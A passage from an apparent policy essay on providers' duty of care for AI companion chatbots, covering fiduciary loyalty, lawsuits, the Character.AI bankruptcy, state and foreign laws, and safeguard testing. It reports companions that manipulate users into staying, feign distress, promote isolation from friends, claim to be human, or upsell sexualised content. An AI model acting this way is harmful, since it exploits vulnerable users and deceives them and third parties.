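Precautions can take away something people value. Browning cites a Stanford study of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which more than 63% said it had helped reduce their loneliness or anxiety, though these are self-reports. A provider that fears lawsuits could make its companion cold, or end every conversation in which someone sounds sad. Fraser and colleagues count the sense of loss that followed changes to Replika and ChatGPT as a secondary harm, and recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with notice.

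The duty requires only reasonable precautions, however, so these losses count in deciding what is reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. A person is careless not to take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. For a companion, B should include any comfort that users lose.

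Suppose an app has a million users, and we value each case of serious harm at $50,000. Ending every emotional conversation after 30 minutes would prevent 100 cases a year, which is worth $5 per user. But if 900,000 people each lose comfort worth $10, the burden is $9 per user, and the precaution isn't reasonable. Checking on users who show signs of dependence might prevent only 60 cases, worth $3 per user. If the checks cost $1 million to run and cause 20,000 people annoyance valued at $10 each, the burden is $1.20 per user, and the provider should carry them out.

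All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The result would also change if the checks flagged far too many people. Some precautions hardly need the calculation, though, such as letting people leave when they say goodbye, which has no downside for them.

Another worry is that a duty of care will become an excuse for running people's lives. Erickson imagines a chatbot that refuses to recommend a vape because it has a duty to protect its users. Erickson thinks it should act like a responsible adviser, who mentions the risks but still gives the information, and refuses only in extreme cases.

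Lange defends users' choices more firmly. Suppose a provider decides that people would be better off with an assistant that disagrees with them more often. It announces the change, explains its reasons and accepts that engagement will fall. Lange argues that this can still breach the duty of good faith, because users signed up for an assistant, not for the company's view of how they should live. The provider should consider offering the change as a setting. Lange makes an exception for changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse or protect third parties, if that is the real reason for them. A provider could presumably also correct a companion that flatters its users, because Lange considers flattery itself a breach of candour.

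### Fraser and colleagues on power

Fraser and colleagues compared three sets of rules for companion chatbots with OpenAI's policies, and sorted the measures into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep out children or stop harmful content. Relational measures deal with unhealthy patterns between the user and the chatbot. Accountability measures make companies report on what they do and answer complaints. The researchers think good regulation needs all three, but that even the best measures combined would fall short.

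The researchers argue that each rule addresses a particular risk but does little to limit the provider's power over people's emotional lives. The company gains attention, data and revenue from intimacy, while users, families and public services deal with the distress and isolation. The researchers compare this to pollution. The incentive exists even if no one at the company wishes anybody harm.

Paul's provider could check his age, block content about suicide, remind him regularly that the companion is a machine and ban clingy goodbyes. It could still train a companion that turns down invitations sent to him, because few people would have listed that as a risk when companions could only talk.

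Fraser and colleagues therefore propose a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They write that people who sell friendship should have to "show real care for their customers". They expect companies to object that they can't know in advance what such an open-ended duty requires. Britain planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but under similar pressure it adopted fairly specific rules instead, and companies that follow them are protected from liability. The researchers would keep specific rules as a minimum, but following them wouldn't by itself prove that a company had met its duty. They would limit the duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness.

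Their argument gives good reason to make the duty broad enough to cover harms that nobody has listed yet. It is a less complete case for requiring providers to act in users' best interests, which is closer to a fiduciary standard than to ordinary care. A company's power over its users is a good reason to watch what it does, but it doesn't determine which uses of that power are wrong. The researchers leave a full theory of the duty to later work.

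### Vulnerability

If providers have to protect vulnerable users, they need to know who those users are. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, criticises the European Union's AI Act for relying on fixed notions of vulnerability. A companion's design and the user's situation can make even a confident person who belongs to no protected group easy to influence, for example on the night their spouse leaves them.

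Figueroa's main example comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who tested Replika in its friendship mode. Three minutes after she downloaded the app, and after sixteen messages, it told her that it missed her and offered her a selfie. The picture was blurred and sexually suggestive, and she had to subscribe to see it clearly. Figueroa objects to this because people talk to a companion as they would to a friend, and the company uses the companion's voice to sell them something. Figueroa would use consumer law, which already restricts disguised selling, to ban all advertising in companions' dialogue.

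*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) distinguishes three sources of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, since everyone can fall ill and needs other people. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as bereavement or poverty. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from something that was supposed to help. The widower in the earlier example is situationally vulnerable because his wife has died. If his AI companion consoled him so constantly that he stopped seeing his friends, he would become pathogenically vulnerable too.

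Even if everybody is vulnerable, the idea can still help a provider decide whom to help first, because people's situations differ and a companion's provider often has unusually good information about them. The companion's memory store may show that a man has just lost his wife, which a shop selling him a television wouldn't know. A provider with that information has less excuse for treating him as an average customer.

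### When a relationship with an assistant is appropriate

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask what makes a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate, especially when the assistant can plan and act for its user. They set out minimum requirements and leave people to decide what else they want from the relationship. Five of the six researchers listed an affiliation with Google DeepMind or Google Research, both part of Google, which now offers Gemini.

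The argument draws on four values from human relationships. A relationship with an AI companion should usually benefit the user more than it burdens them. It should allow for flourishing, so the user can still grow and develop. It should respect autonomy by leaving the user's choices informed and free from coercion. The fourth value, care, applies mainly to the developer, which should be committed to meeting the needs that people come to depend on its product for.

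Manzini and colleagues also distinguish emotional dependence from material dependence, in which leaving causes practical difficulties. A visually impaired person might decide not to join a programme that helps people get around the city because an assistant already does this well. If the developer then drops the feature, the person is left without either form of help. The researchers conclude that developers should protect users when withdrawing a service, ask users what they need, and avoid trying to meet needs they aren't competent to meet.

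A company has to make such plans before it gets into trouble. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence. A buyer might keep the model running without taking on any commitment to the people who had confided in it.

Manzini and colleagues think that some of the moral reasons behind the duties of doctors and therapists also apply to developers, though they don't claim that developers have the same duties. They also argue that there are limits to what an assistant should do for its user. A relationship that is good for the user can still be inappropriate if the user neglects relatives who depend on them, or if the assistant's loyalty to the user disproportionately harms other people.

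The researchers acknowledge that some people want an AI precisely because it isn't human, and these people may not want the relationship to follow the norms of friendship. The four values can also conflict, for example when someone freely chooses a relationship that leaves little room for growth.

### Loyalty and retention

Under the law of agency, someone who acts for another person normally owes them loyalty as well as care. An estate agent selling your house, for example, must not arrange a cheap sale to her cousin. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies this duty of loyalty to AI agents and argues that a company risks breaching it by giving an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

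Loyalty matters more once a companion has tools. If a companion can only talk, Paul can ignore its suggestion to stay at home. But if it writes his refusals and he approves them after a glance, it has much more influence over whether his colleague asks again.

Lange distinguishes three kinds of metric. Measures of whether users benefit create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. Retention and revenue do create a conflict, because the provider gains from them even when the user doesn't. Lange takes three responses from fiduciary law. The provider should eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise it should keep the conflict from influencing decisions about users. If it can do neither, it should stop the activity.

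A human adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, but when a provider trains a companion to retain users, the conflict of interest becomes part of how the companion behaves, and current methods can't easily remove it. Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from the teams that shape the companion, letting outsiders review the training, and recording the reasons for decisions that affect users. Outside review is probably the most important of these measures, because separate teams would still work for the same company and know what it wanted.

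One could object that every paid helper hopes to keep their clients, and nobody calls an accountant disloyal for wanting to be rehired. That is true, and Lange accepts that providers may make a profit and take an interest in engagement. But it matters how they use engagement figures. A provider can count returning users to forecast its income without changing anything the companion does. Choosing between two versions of the companion based on which one retains more users is riskier. Training the companion on retention is riskier still if it also manages people's calendars, as Paul's does.

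A company that offers a companion able to spend money and send messages for its users may hope to keep them as customers, but that hope should not influence what the companion does with their time, money or friends. Commission should not influence these decisions either. If a provider earns less whenever the companion claims a refund, the provider needs a way to keep that fact out of the companion's training and instructions.

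Khan and Pozen object more broadly that fiduciary duties to users would undercut the duties that technology companies' directors owe to shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) defends Balkin's model against them. Directors already have to obey the law when breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users could settle a conflict that a voluntary promise leaves open. Khan and Pozen also fear that talk of fiduciaries will make people complacent about the power of large platforms and less interested in stronger regulation. This objection is harder to answer, since a company could advertise its loyalty while its income still depended on holding people's attention. Lange offers the fiduciary account as a supplement to regulation and competition policy.

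### Three test cases

**An adult who prefers the companion.** Ruth is 58, works full time and finds dinner parties exhausting. She has had close friends and now prefers to spend her evenings with her companion. She sleeps well and can skip a night without distress. She isn't dependent in the sense used here, and a duty of care gives the provider no reason to push her towards other people. Manzini and colleagues value flourishing, but they don't think everyone should have to use an AI for self-improvement.

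The provider's own conduct still matters. If the companion has spent a year telling Ruth that her friends don't understand her, the provider helped create her preference and can't use it as a defence. If it hasn't, the provider should leave her alone and make it easy for her to change her mind. Telling these cases from dependence is hard, because a dependent person might describe their life just as Ruth does. One useful sign of dependence would be that the person had tried to cut down and failed. Lange suggests that independent reviewers could check the provider's judgements.

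Suppose Paul tells his AI companion to cancel his only dinner with friends this month. By refusing, the companion would assume an authority over Paul that nobody gave it, but cancelling immediately would treat the dinner as a routine appointment. A good human assistant who knew Paul would probably ask whether he would rather move it to next week, and cancel if he still wanted to. The companion should do the same. It should not invent an illness as his excuse, because his friends deserve honesty too. If Paul had also written that nobody would miss him, the companion should treat that as more urgent than the dinner and help him reach someone.

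The same message to Paul's friends would be disloyal if cancelling was the companion's idea, encouraged by retention training, or if the provider had secretly instructed it to protect his evening sessions. This would be true even if Paul approved the message and had a pleasant night in. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know who first suggested cancelling, not only that Paul approved.

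Suppose a woman builds her own companion by running an open model on her computer and adding a memory file, a timer and an email account. No company sets a retention target or can change the companion overnight. Lange's fiduciary account doesn't settle this case. The argument for a provider's duty of care mostly fails too, because she both controls the companion and relies on it. She avoids the conflict of interest, but nobody else is watching for signs that she is in trouble.

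Some duties remain with other people. The model's developer decided how to train it, and whoever wrote the timer should warn users if it sends messages by default. If she used a company's hosted model, as many builders do, that company could still change or withdraw it. She also has a duty to the people her companion writes to, who never agreed to take part in her experiment. If she publishes her system and keeps it running for others, she becomes a provider.

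## What courts and legislatures have required

Paul cannot enforce a moral duty. He would need a legal one, and courts and statutes do not yet offer much to somebody in his position. No court appears to have held a chatbot company liable, after a trial, for a user's death or emotional harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. But Air Canada was using the chatbot for customer service, not selling companionship, and the passenger had lost only money.

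Claims about companions have so far produced one important preliminary ruling and several settlements. Most of the rest are still allegations.

### The ruling in Garcia

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 over the suicide of her son, the 14-year-old in Wang and colleagues' incident records. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling of 21 May 2025 doesn't establish what happened or who caused it.

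Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters say, as it protects films and video games. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Her ruling left the question open, and the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

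The ruling also addressed product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took care in making it. Courts have often refused to apply this to books and films, since an idea is not a product. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also let the negligence claim and claims against Google continue, but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

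A defect in the app will sometimes be hard to tell from an idea expressed in it. A character's declaration of love is expression, but training a model to make such declarations because they raise retention looks more like design. The distinction may be easier to apply to companions with tools. A timer that activates the model, a store of a teenager's confessions and a permission to pay deposits are all parts of the app, and a card payment is hard to describe as an idea. Messages to other people are harder to classify because they consist of words.

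In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, but did not publish the terms. The settlements ended the claims before any court decided whether the families were right, and no appeal court would review Conway's reasoning in Garcia's case. Other judges can consider that reasoning but don't have to follow it.

### What the bankruptcy does to the claims

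Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The company named its potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators among the causes, but it was also losing money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's declaration, which 404 Media had reported. The company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but in August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

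The bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Anyone the company has injured normally becomes an unsecured creditor, who shares whatever money is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. A family whose settlement the company had agreed to but not yet paid would be in the same position. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the company would treat the lawsuits.

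Character.AI's creditors may have little money to share. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the auction on 1 December brought a bid of over $32 million for the platform, and Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The two sales total slightly more than $52 million. But if the company kept losing money at its August rate, it would lose over $20 million between filing for bankruptcy and the planned completion of the sales at the end of December, and the costs of keeping the business open are paid before the debts it owed when it filed.

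Claimants generally can't sue the new owner over what the characters did before the sale. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. In such a sale, old claims usually attach to the money the buyer pays and don't follow the business. The buyer is still responsible for what it does with the characters afterwards. Google is not bankrupt, so the pause doesn't normally protect it. Future claimants may have a better chance of being paid if they can show that Google shares responsibility, or if the company's insurers cover their claims.

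### Who gets the conversations

The sale is also the largest test so far of what happens to a companion's memories when its provider fails. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was a day old when Character Technologies chose its offer as the opening bid. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the offer was $10 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the company later named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as the bidder's backer.

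Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The assets included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. Constantin writes that each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, along with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. The company's buyer would therefore receive scores meant to help protect suicidal users. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the states also complained that the buyer would have no obligation to honour requests to delete data.

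The company replied on 2 December that it was not selling to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform, and that the data would move so that people could keep their characters and chat histories. Many users would be far more upset to lose their characters than to have a new owner. The company also said that accounts of users under 18 would not transfer, which is a real concession, but it can exclude only the minors it knows about. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes an October filing in which the states argued that weak age checks had probably led the company to classify many children as adults.

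American bankruptcy law has a narrow safeguard for personal data. If a company's privacy policy promised not to transfer personal information, the court must normally appoint an ombudsman to examine any sale that would break the promise. Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. But Bot Mutiny points out that the policy also allowed transfers, so the safeguard may not apply. The court must still approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

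In their October filing, the states also asked for conditions that no statute clearly imposes on a buyer. They wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before any sale, and a ban on using chats to train models in ways users had not agreed to. They pointed out that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The allegations in the best-known case against a general assistant remain unproven. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents say that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product.

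Their complaint blames specific design features: a memory that accumulated intimate details, a manner that imitated human empathy, constant agreement and a tendency to prolong conversations. If a court accepts that theory, product liability could apply to a memory store, even though hardly any chatbot statute regulates one.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. But a system can recommend a crisis line many times and still say dangerous things in between, so the number of referrals is weak evidence of safety. To win, the Raines will probably have to show that a safer design was possible and would have made a difference.

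Others soon sued OpenAI, as the Raines had. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful death suits, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

### The states as plaintiffs

Attorneys general have an advantage over families because under consumer protection law they can often win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

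Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, alleging that the company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. In the October filing, the states said Kentucky's attorney general was the only one to have sued the company. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". The board treats this as practising medicine without a licence.

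The bankruptcy affects these cases less than it affects the families' suits, since a government can normally keep enforcing its laws against a bankrupt company. But the government can't collect a fine ahead of other creditors, and an order requiring Character Technologies to change the app would do little once someone else owned the app.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to JCOTS, the state claims that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT led ordinary people to think it had clinical expertise. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has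 built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

These suits are mostly about what OpenAI told the public. If the states win, OpenAI could comply partly by making more modest claims in its advertising, which would do little to help someone already attached.

### California's SB 243

California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, characters in video games that stick to the game, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship. A general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people use for much more than productivity, probably falls within the definition. An operator has these duties:

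- If a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human, tell them clearly that they aren't.
- Don't offer the chatbot at all without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish it.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, tell them that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Take reasonable measures against producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
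- Warn everyone that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- From July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals the chatbot made and what protocols the operator uses.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This may turn out to be the law's most important clause, since people can sue without waiting for the attorney general to act. But they can sue only over a breach of one of the duties above. For example, a user whose companion begged him not to leave would have no claim under SB 243 if the companion had a crisis protocol and he knew it was software.

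The duties towards minors also depend on the operator knowing a user's age, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after industry representatives obtained changes, including the exemptions for games and speakers.

### New York's companion law

New York legislated first, through its 2025 budget, and its law took effect that November. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user, including adults, that they aren't communicating with a human. It has to do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

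New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. The law uses these features only to decide which systems it covers. It requires companies to post notices and have a crisis protocol, but it doesn't limit how much a companion remembers or how many unprompted questions it asks.

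The law also exempts systems primarily designed and marketed to improve efficiency or provide research or technical help. OpenAI and Meta market Dots and Muse as helpers, so they could argue that the law doesn't cover these products, even when a user has named her agent and confides in it every night.

### Sixteen more laws

Legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to JCOTS. That count excludes the 2025 laws in New York and California, though several states drew on California's SB 243. Most of the proposals require regular notices that the chatbot isn't human, crisis protocols and annual reports, and bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. They also give minors extra protection, exempt many kinds of chatbot and leave enforcement to the attorney general.

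Ten of the sixteen have specific provisions for minors. One reason is that the executive order President Trump signed in December 2025, which discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws, made an exception for child safety.

Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, shows how far a state can go within that exception. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against a list of manipulative techniques when the user is a minor. These include prompting the child to return for companionship, feigning distress when the child wants to leave, promoting isolation from family and friends, and asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them. The list covers much of what the farewell audit found companion apps doing, but these protections don't apply to adults.

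JCOTS identifies several weaknesses in these laws. Their exemptions may cover mainstream chatbots, terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and no technical agency exists to clarify them. Attorneys general also have many other consumer problems to handle. Companies could also challenge the laws under the First Amendment, using the speech argument that Conway left open in Garcia.

The commission also found no policy reason to distinguish companions from general chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design. Many of the laws depend on this distinction. A law limited to products sold as companions would miss most companionship use, which happens on general assistants.

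### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

No federal chatbot law had passed by August 2026. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act was the furthest along, having passed the House. It would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The GUARD Act, which had only been introduced, would ban minors from AI companions and require companion users to verify their age. The SAFE BOTs Act would require disclosures and break reminders for minors and a four-year study of chatbots' effects on their mental health. It would also block states from passing laws on the same matters, so it could replace Washington State's list with something weaker.

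The Federal Trade Commission can act without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test their companions for harm and limit the effects on children. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A year later JCOTS had no findings or penalties to report. Publishing the companies' answers would be valuable because they should show what the companies measure.

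### Australia and Europe

Australia regulates companions mainly by restricting what children can see. Its eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes in September 2025, and they began to apply to companion chatbots in March 2026. A provider whose chatbot can produce sexual or violent material, or material about self-harm, must keep it from children, which generally means checking users' ages rather than relying on what they report. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. Because the codes treat companions like other sources of harmful content, they do little to address a companion that is affectionate and polite but very hard to leave.

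Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Since August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

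The ban on manipulation applies to adults and isn't limited to conversation, but it would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that a technique distorted someone's decision and that significant harm was likely to follow. A single reply that keeps a user talking for one more minute would not meet that test, though years of such replies might. To prove it, the regulator would need evidence about the user's life that even the provider may not have.

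Two other European measures could matter more. The Digital Fairness Act is meant to deal with manipulative and addictive design across online services. The European Commission had planned to propose it late in 2026, and it will have no legal force until the European Parliament and member states agree on a text. The new Product Liability Directive will apply much sooner, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also holds manufacturers responsible for defects that arise after a sale while the product remains under their control, such as those caused by an update. European claimants will therefore not need a judge to decide whether an app is a product, as Garcia did, but they will still have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

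Italy's regulator has made the clearest official finding against a companion company, under data protection law. In April 2025, two years after blocking Replika, it fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had explained its data use poorly to users, and had no effective way of keeping children out. It also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model. The fine was for mishandling personal data and does not establish that Replika harmed anyone.

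### China's rules on human-like AI

China has come closest to regulating the relationship between users and AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. The authorities issued a final version in April 2026 that kept the draft's general approach and took effect in July.

The draft told providers not to design a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It banned "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and services that damage their relationships with other people. Providers had to detect signs of dependence, remind people after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. Users could delete their conversations, and a provider needed separate consent to train a model on those conversations.

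These rules include many of the relational measures that Fraser and colleagues called for. But providers have to monitor users closely to detect dependence, and the Chinese government has wide powers to demand the information companies hold. The rules also require companions to avoid politically forbidden content. Other countries could copy the ban on encouraging dependence without the censorship, though they would still have to decide how much monitoring to accept. A ban on designing for dependence also requires a test for dependence, and no one has shown that any existing questionnaire or classifier can reliably serve as one for individual users.

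### Do the rules reach what a companion does?

Almost all of these rules date from when companions only talked. The table shows whether each one covers the features an agentic companion adds. Its entries are interpretations of the texts, which courts have barely begun to test.

| Rules | Memory | Proactive messages | Purchases | Messages to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Definition only | No | No | Possibly a disclosure |
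| New York | Definition only | Definition only | No | No |
| Washington, minors only | No | Yes, if they urge a return for companionship | Yes, if tied to the relationship | No |
| Australia's codes | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | Only if manipulative and seriously harmful | Only if manipulative and seriously harmful | Disclosure that it is AI |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Indirectly | No | Partly |
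| China's measures | Deletion and consent | Partly | Partly | No |

**Memory.** European data protection law gives people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data and, in many cases, to take it elsewhere. Personal data includes opinions about a person, so these rights should cover a conclusion such as "she is afraid of being left" as well as the sentence it came from. The right to take data elsewhere, however, generally covers only what the user provided. The American chatbot laws described here have no equivalent, although some states' general privacy laws offer similar rights. To change this, JCOTS suggests that minors' accounts could keep no data between chats by default, and that a chatbot could be exempt from the rules if its retained memory didn't let users resume a relationship with it. The exemption would give companies a reason to leave memory out of products that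 don't need it.

**Proactive messages.** Disclosure rules are designed for users who start a conversation and then stay too long. A companion that sends one affectionate message every evening might never trigger a three-hour reminder, because none of its conversations lasts three hours. Only Washington's law and China's measures directly address attempts to draw users back, and Washington's law protects only minors.

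For purchases, general law matters more than chatbot law. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for a person who doesn't know about that particular deal. A user who authorised her companion to shop may therefore have to pay for what it buys, whatever persuaded her to authorise it. In the EU, she usually has 14 days to return goods bought online, such as a television. That right wouldn't let her recover the deposit on a restaurant table booked for Friday, because it excludes catering booked for a specific date.

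**Messages to third parties.** The EU's disclosure rule protects anyone who interacts directly with the system, so if a companion chats with a third party on its own, its provider should make sure that person knows they are talking to an AI. California's rule refers to a "reasonable person" who would be misled, which could arguably include third parties too. Neither rule clearly applies when the companion drafts a message and the user approves it, because the message is then arguably the user's own.

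That exception covers most of what happened to Paul. If he were 15 and lived in Washington, the provider would have to take reasonable measures from January to prevent the companion from isolating him from his friends. At 45, he would have to rely on general consumer law or product liability, and persuade a court that a polite message he had approved himself resulted from a defect.

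## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Since the law would do little for Paul, his protection depends mostly on what his provider chooses to build. Companies and researchers have proposed many safeguards and tested some. But almost all the tests check what a system says or does, and hardly any follow the people who use it, so a companion could pass every test while its users became more dependent.

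### Reminders and breaks

The simplest safeguard is a notice that the companion is an AI, which the program can show at set times, whatever the model writes. The notice is meant for people like Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. It probably does less about attachment. The women whom Feng and colleagues interviewed already knew they were talking to software but still experienced it as somebody independent. The month-long trials didn't compare people who saw notices with people who didn't, so the effect on attachment is unknown.

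Break prompts, which several laws now require for minors, interrupt long sessions. They work only if the program measures the right thing. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested the teen mode that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The mode adds protections to accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17.

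In nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw two break reminders, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject would avoid them without trying. They are also easy to dismiss, even when they are well timed.

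### Crisis referral

Crisis referral means recognising that someone may be in danger and directing them to a hotline, a professional or a person they trust. In one test, three child psychiatrists marked 201 of 390 mental health prompts as needing a referral. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the teen mode launched.

| What the reply included | Before | After |
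|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The changes were uneven. Hotline referrals for depression fell from 63% to 3%, while those for substance use rose from 4% to 58%. After the launch, ChatGPT recommended help in 27 of 30 conversations about ADHD that the psychiatrists thought didn't need it. A teenager who sees a referral every time may stop reading them. Nearly every crisis reply before the launch contained a question, such as whether the user was safe right now, but only 13% did afterwards.

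The clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It failed mainly at connecting people with help. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's models during the months of testing, so the comparison can't show that the teen mode caused the decline.

A parent who links an account is supposed to receive an alert when a teenager is at high risk. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some had been linked for longer. Accounts that the testers had used for weeks produced four alerts in all. Some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures.

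Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The rating depends on how severe each possible harm is as well as how likely, and it doesn't measure how many teenagers come to harm. Unreliable crisis referral was enough to earn ChatGPT the lowest grade for safety. In an earlier assessment with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all failed to respond properly to common mental health conditions in young people.

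### Training against exclusive attachment

A developer can also train the model to be kind without encouraging people to depend on it. OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements of this. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which supplements the safety document published with the model, compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on what the company calls emotional reliance. A language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT, and the score is the share of replies that pass. The August 2025 version scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, so failures fell from about half of the replies to about one in 40.

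OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 49% failure rate does not mean that ChatGPT encouraged dependence in half of its emotional conversations that August. If one conversation in 1,000 was as hard as those on the test (an invented figure), and the model handled all the others well, it would have failed in about one conversation in 2,000 overall. OpenAI says only that the error rates don't represent average use.

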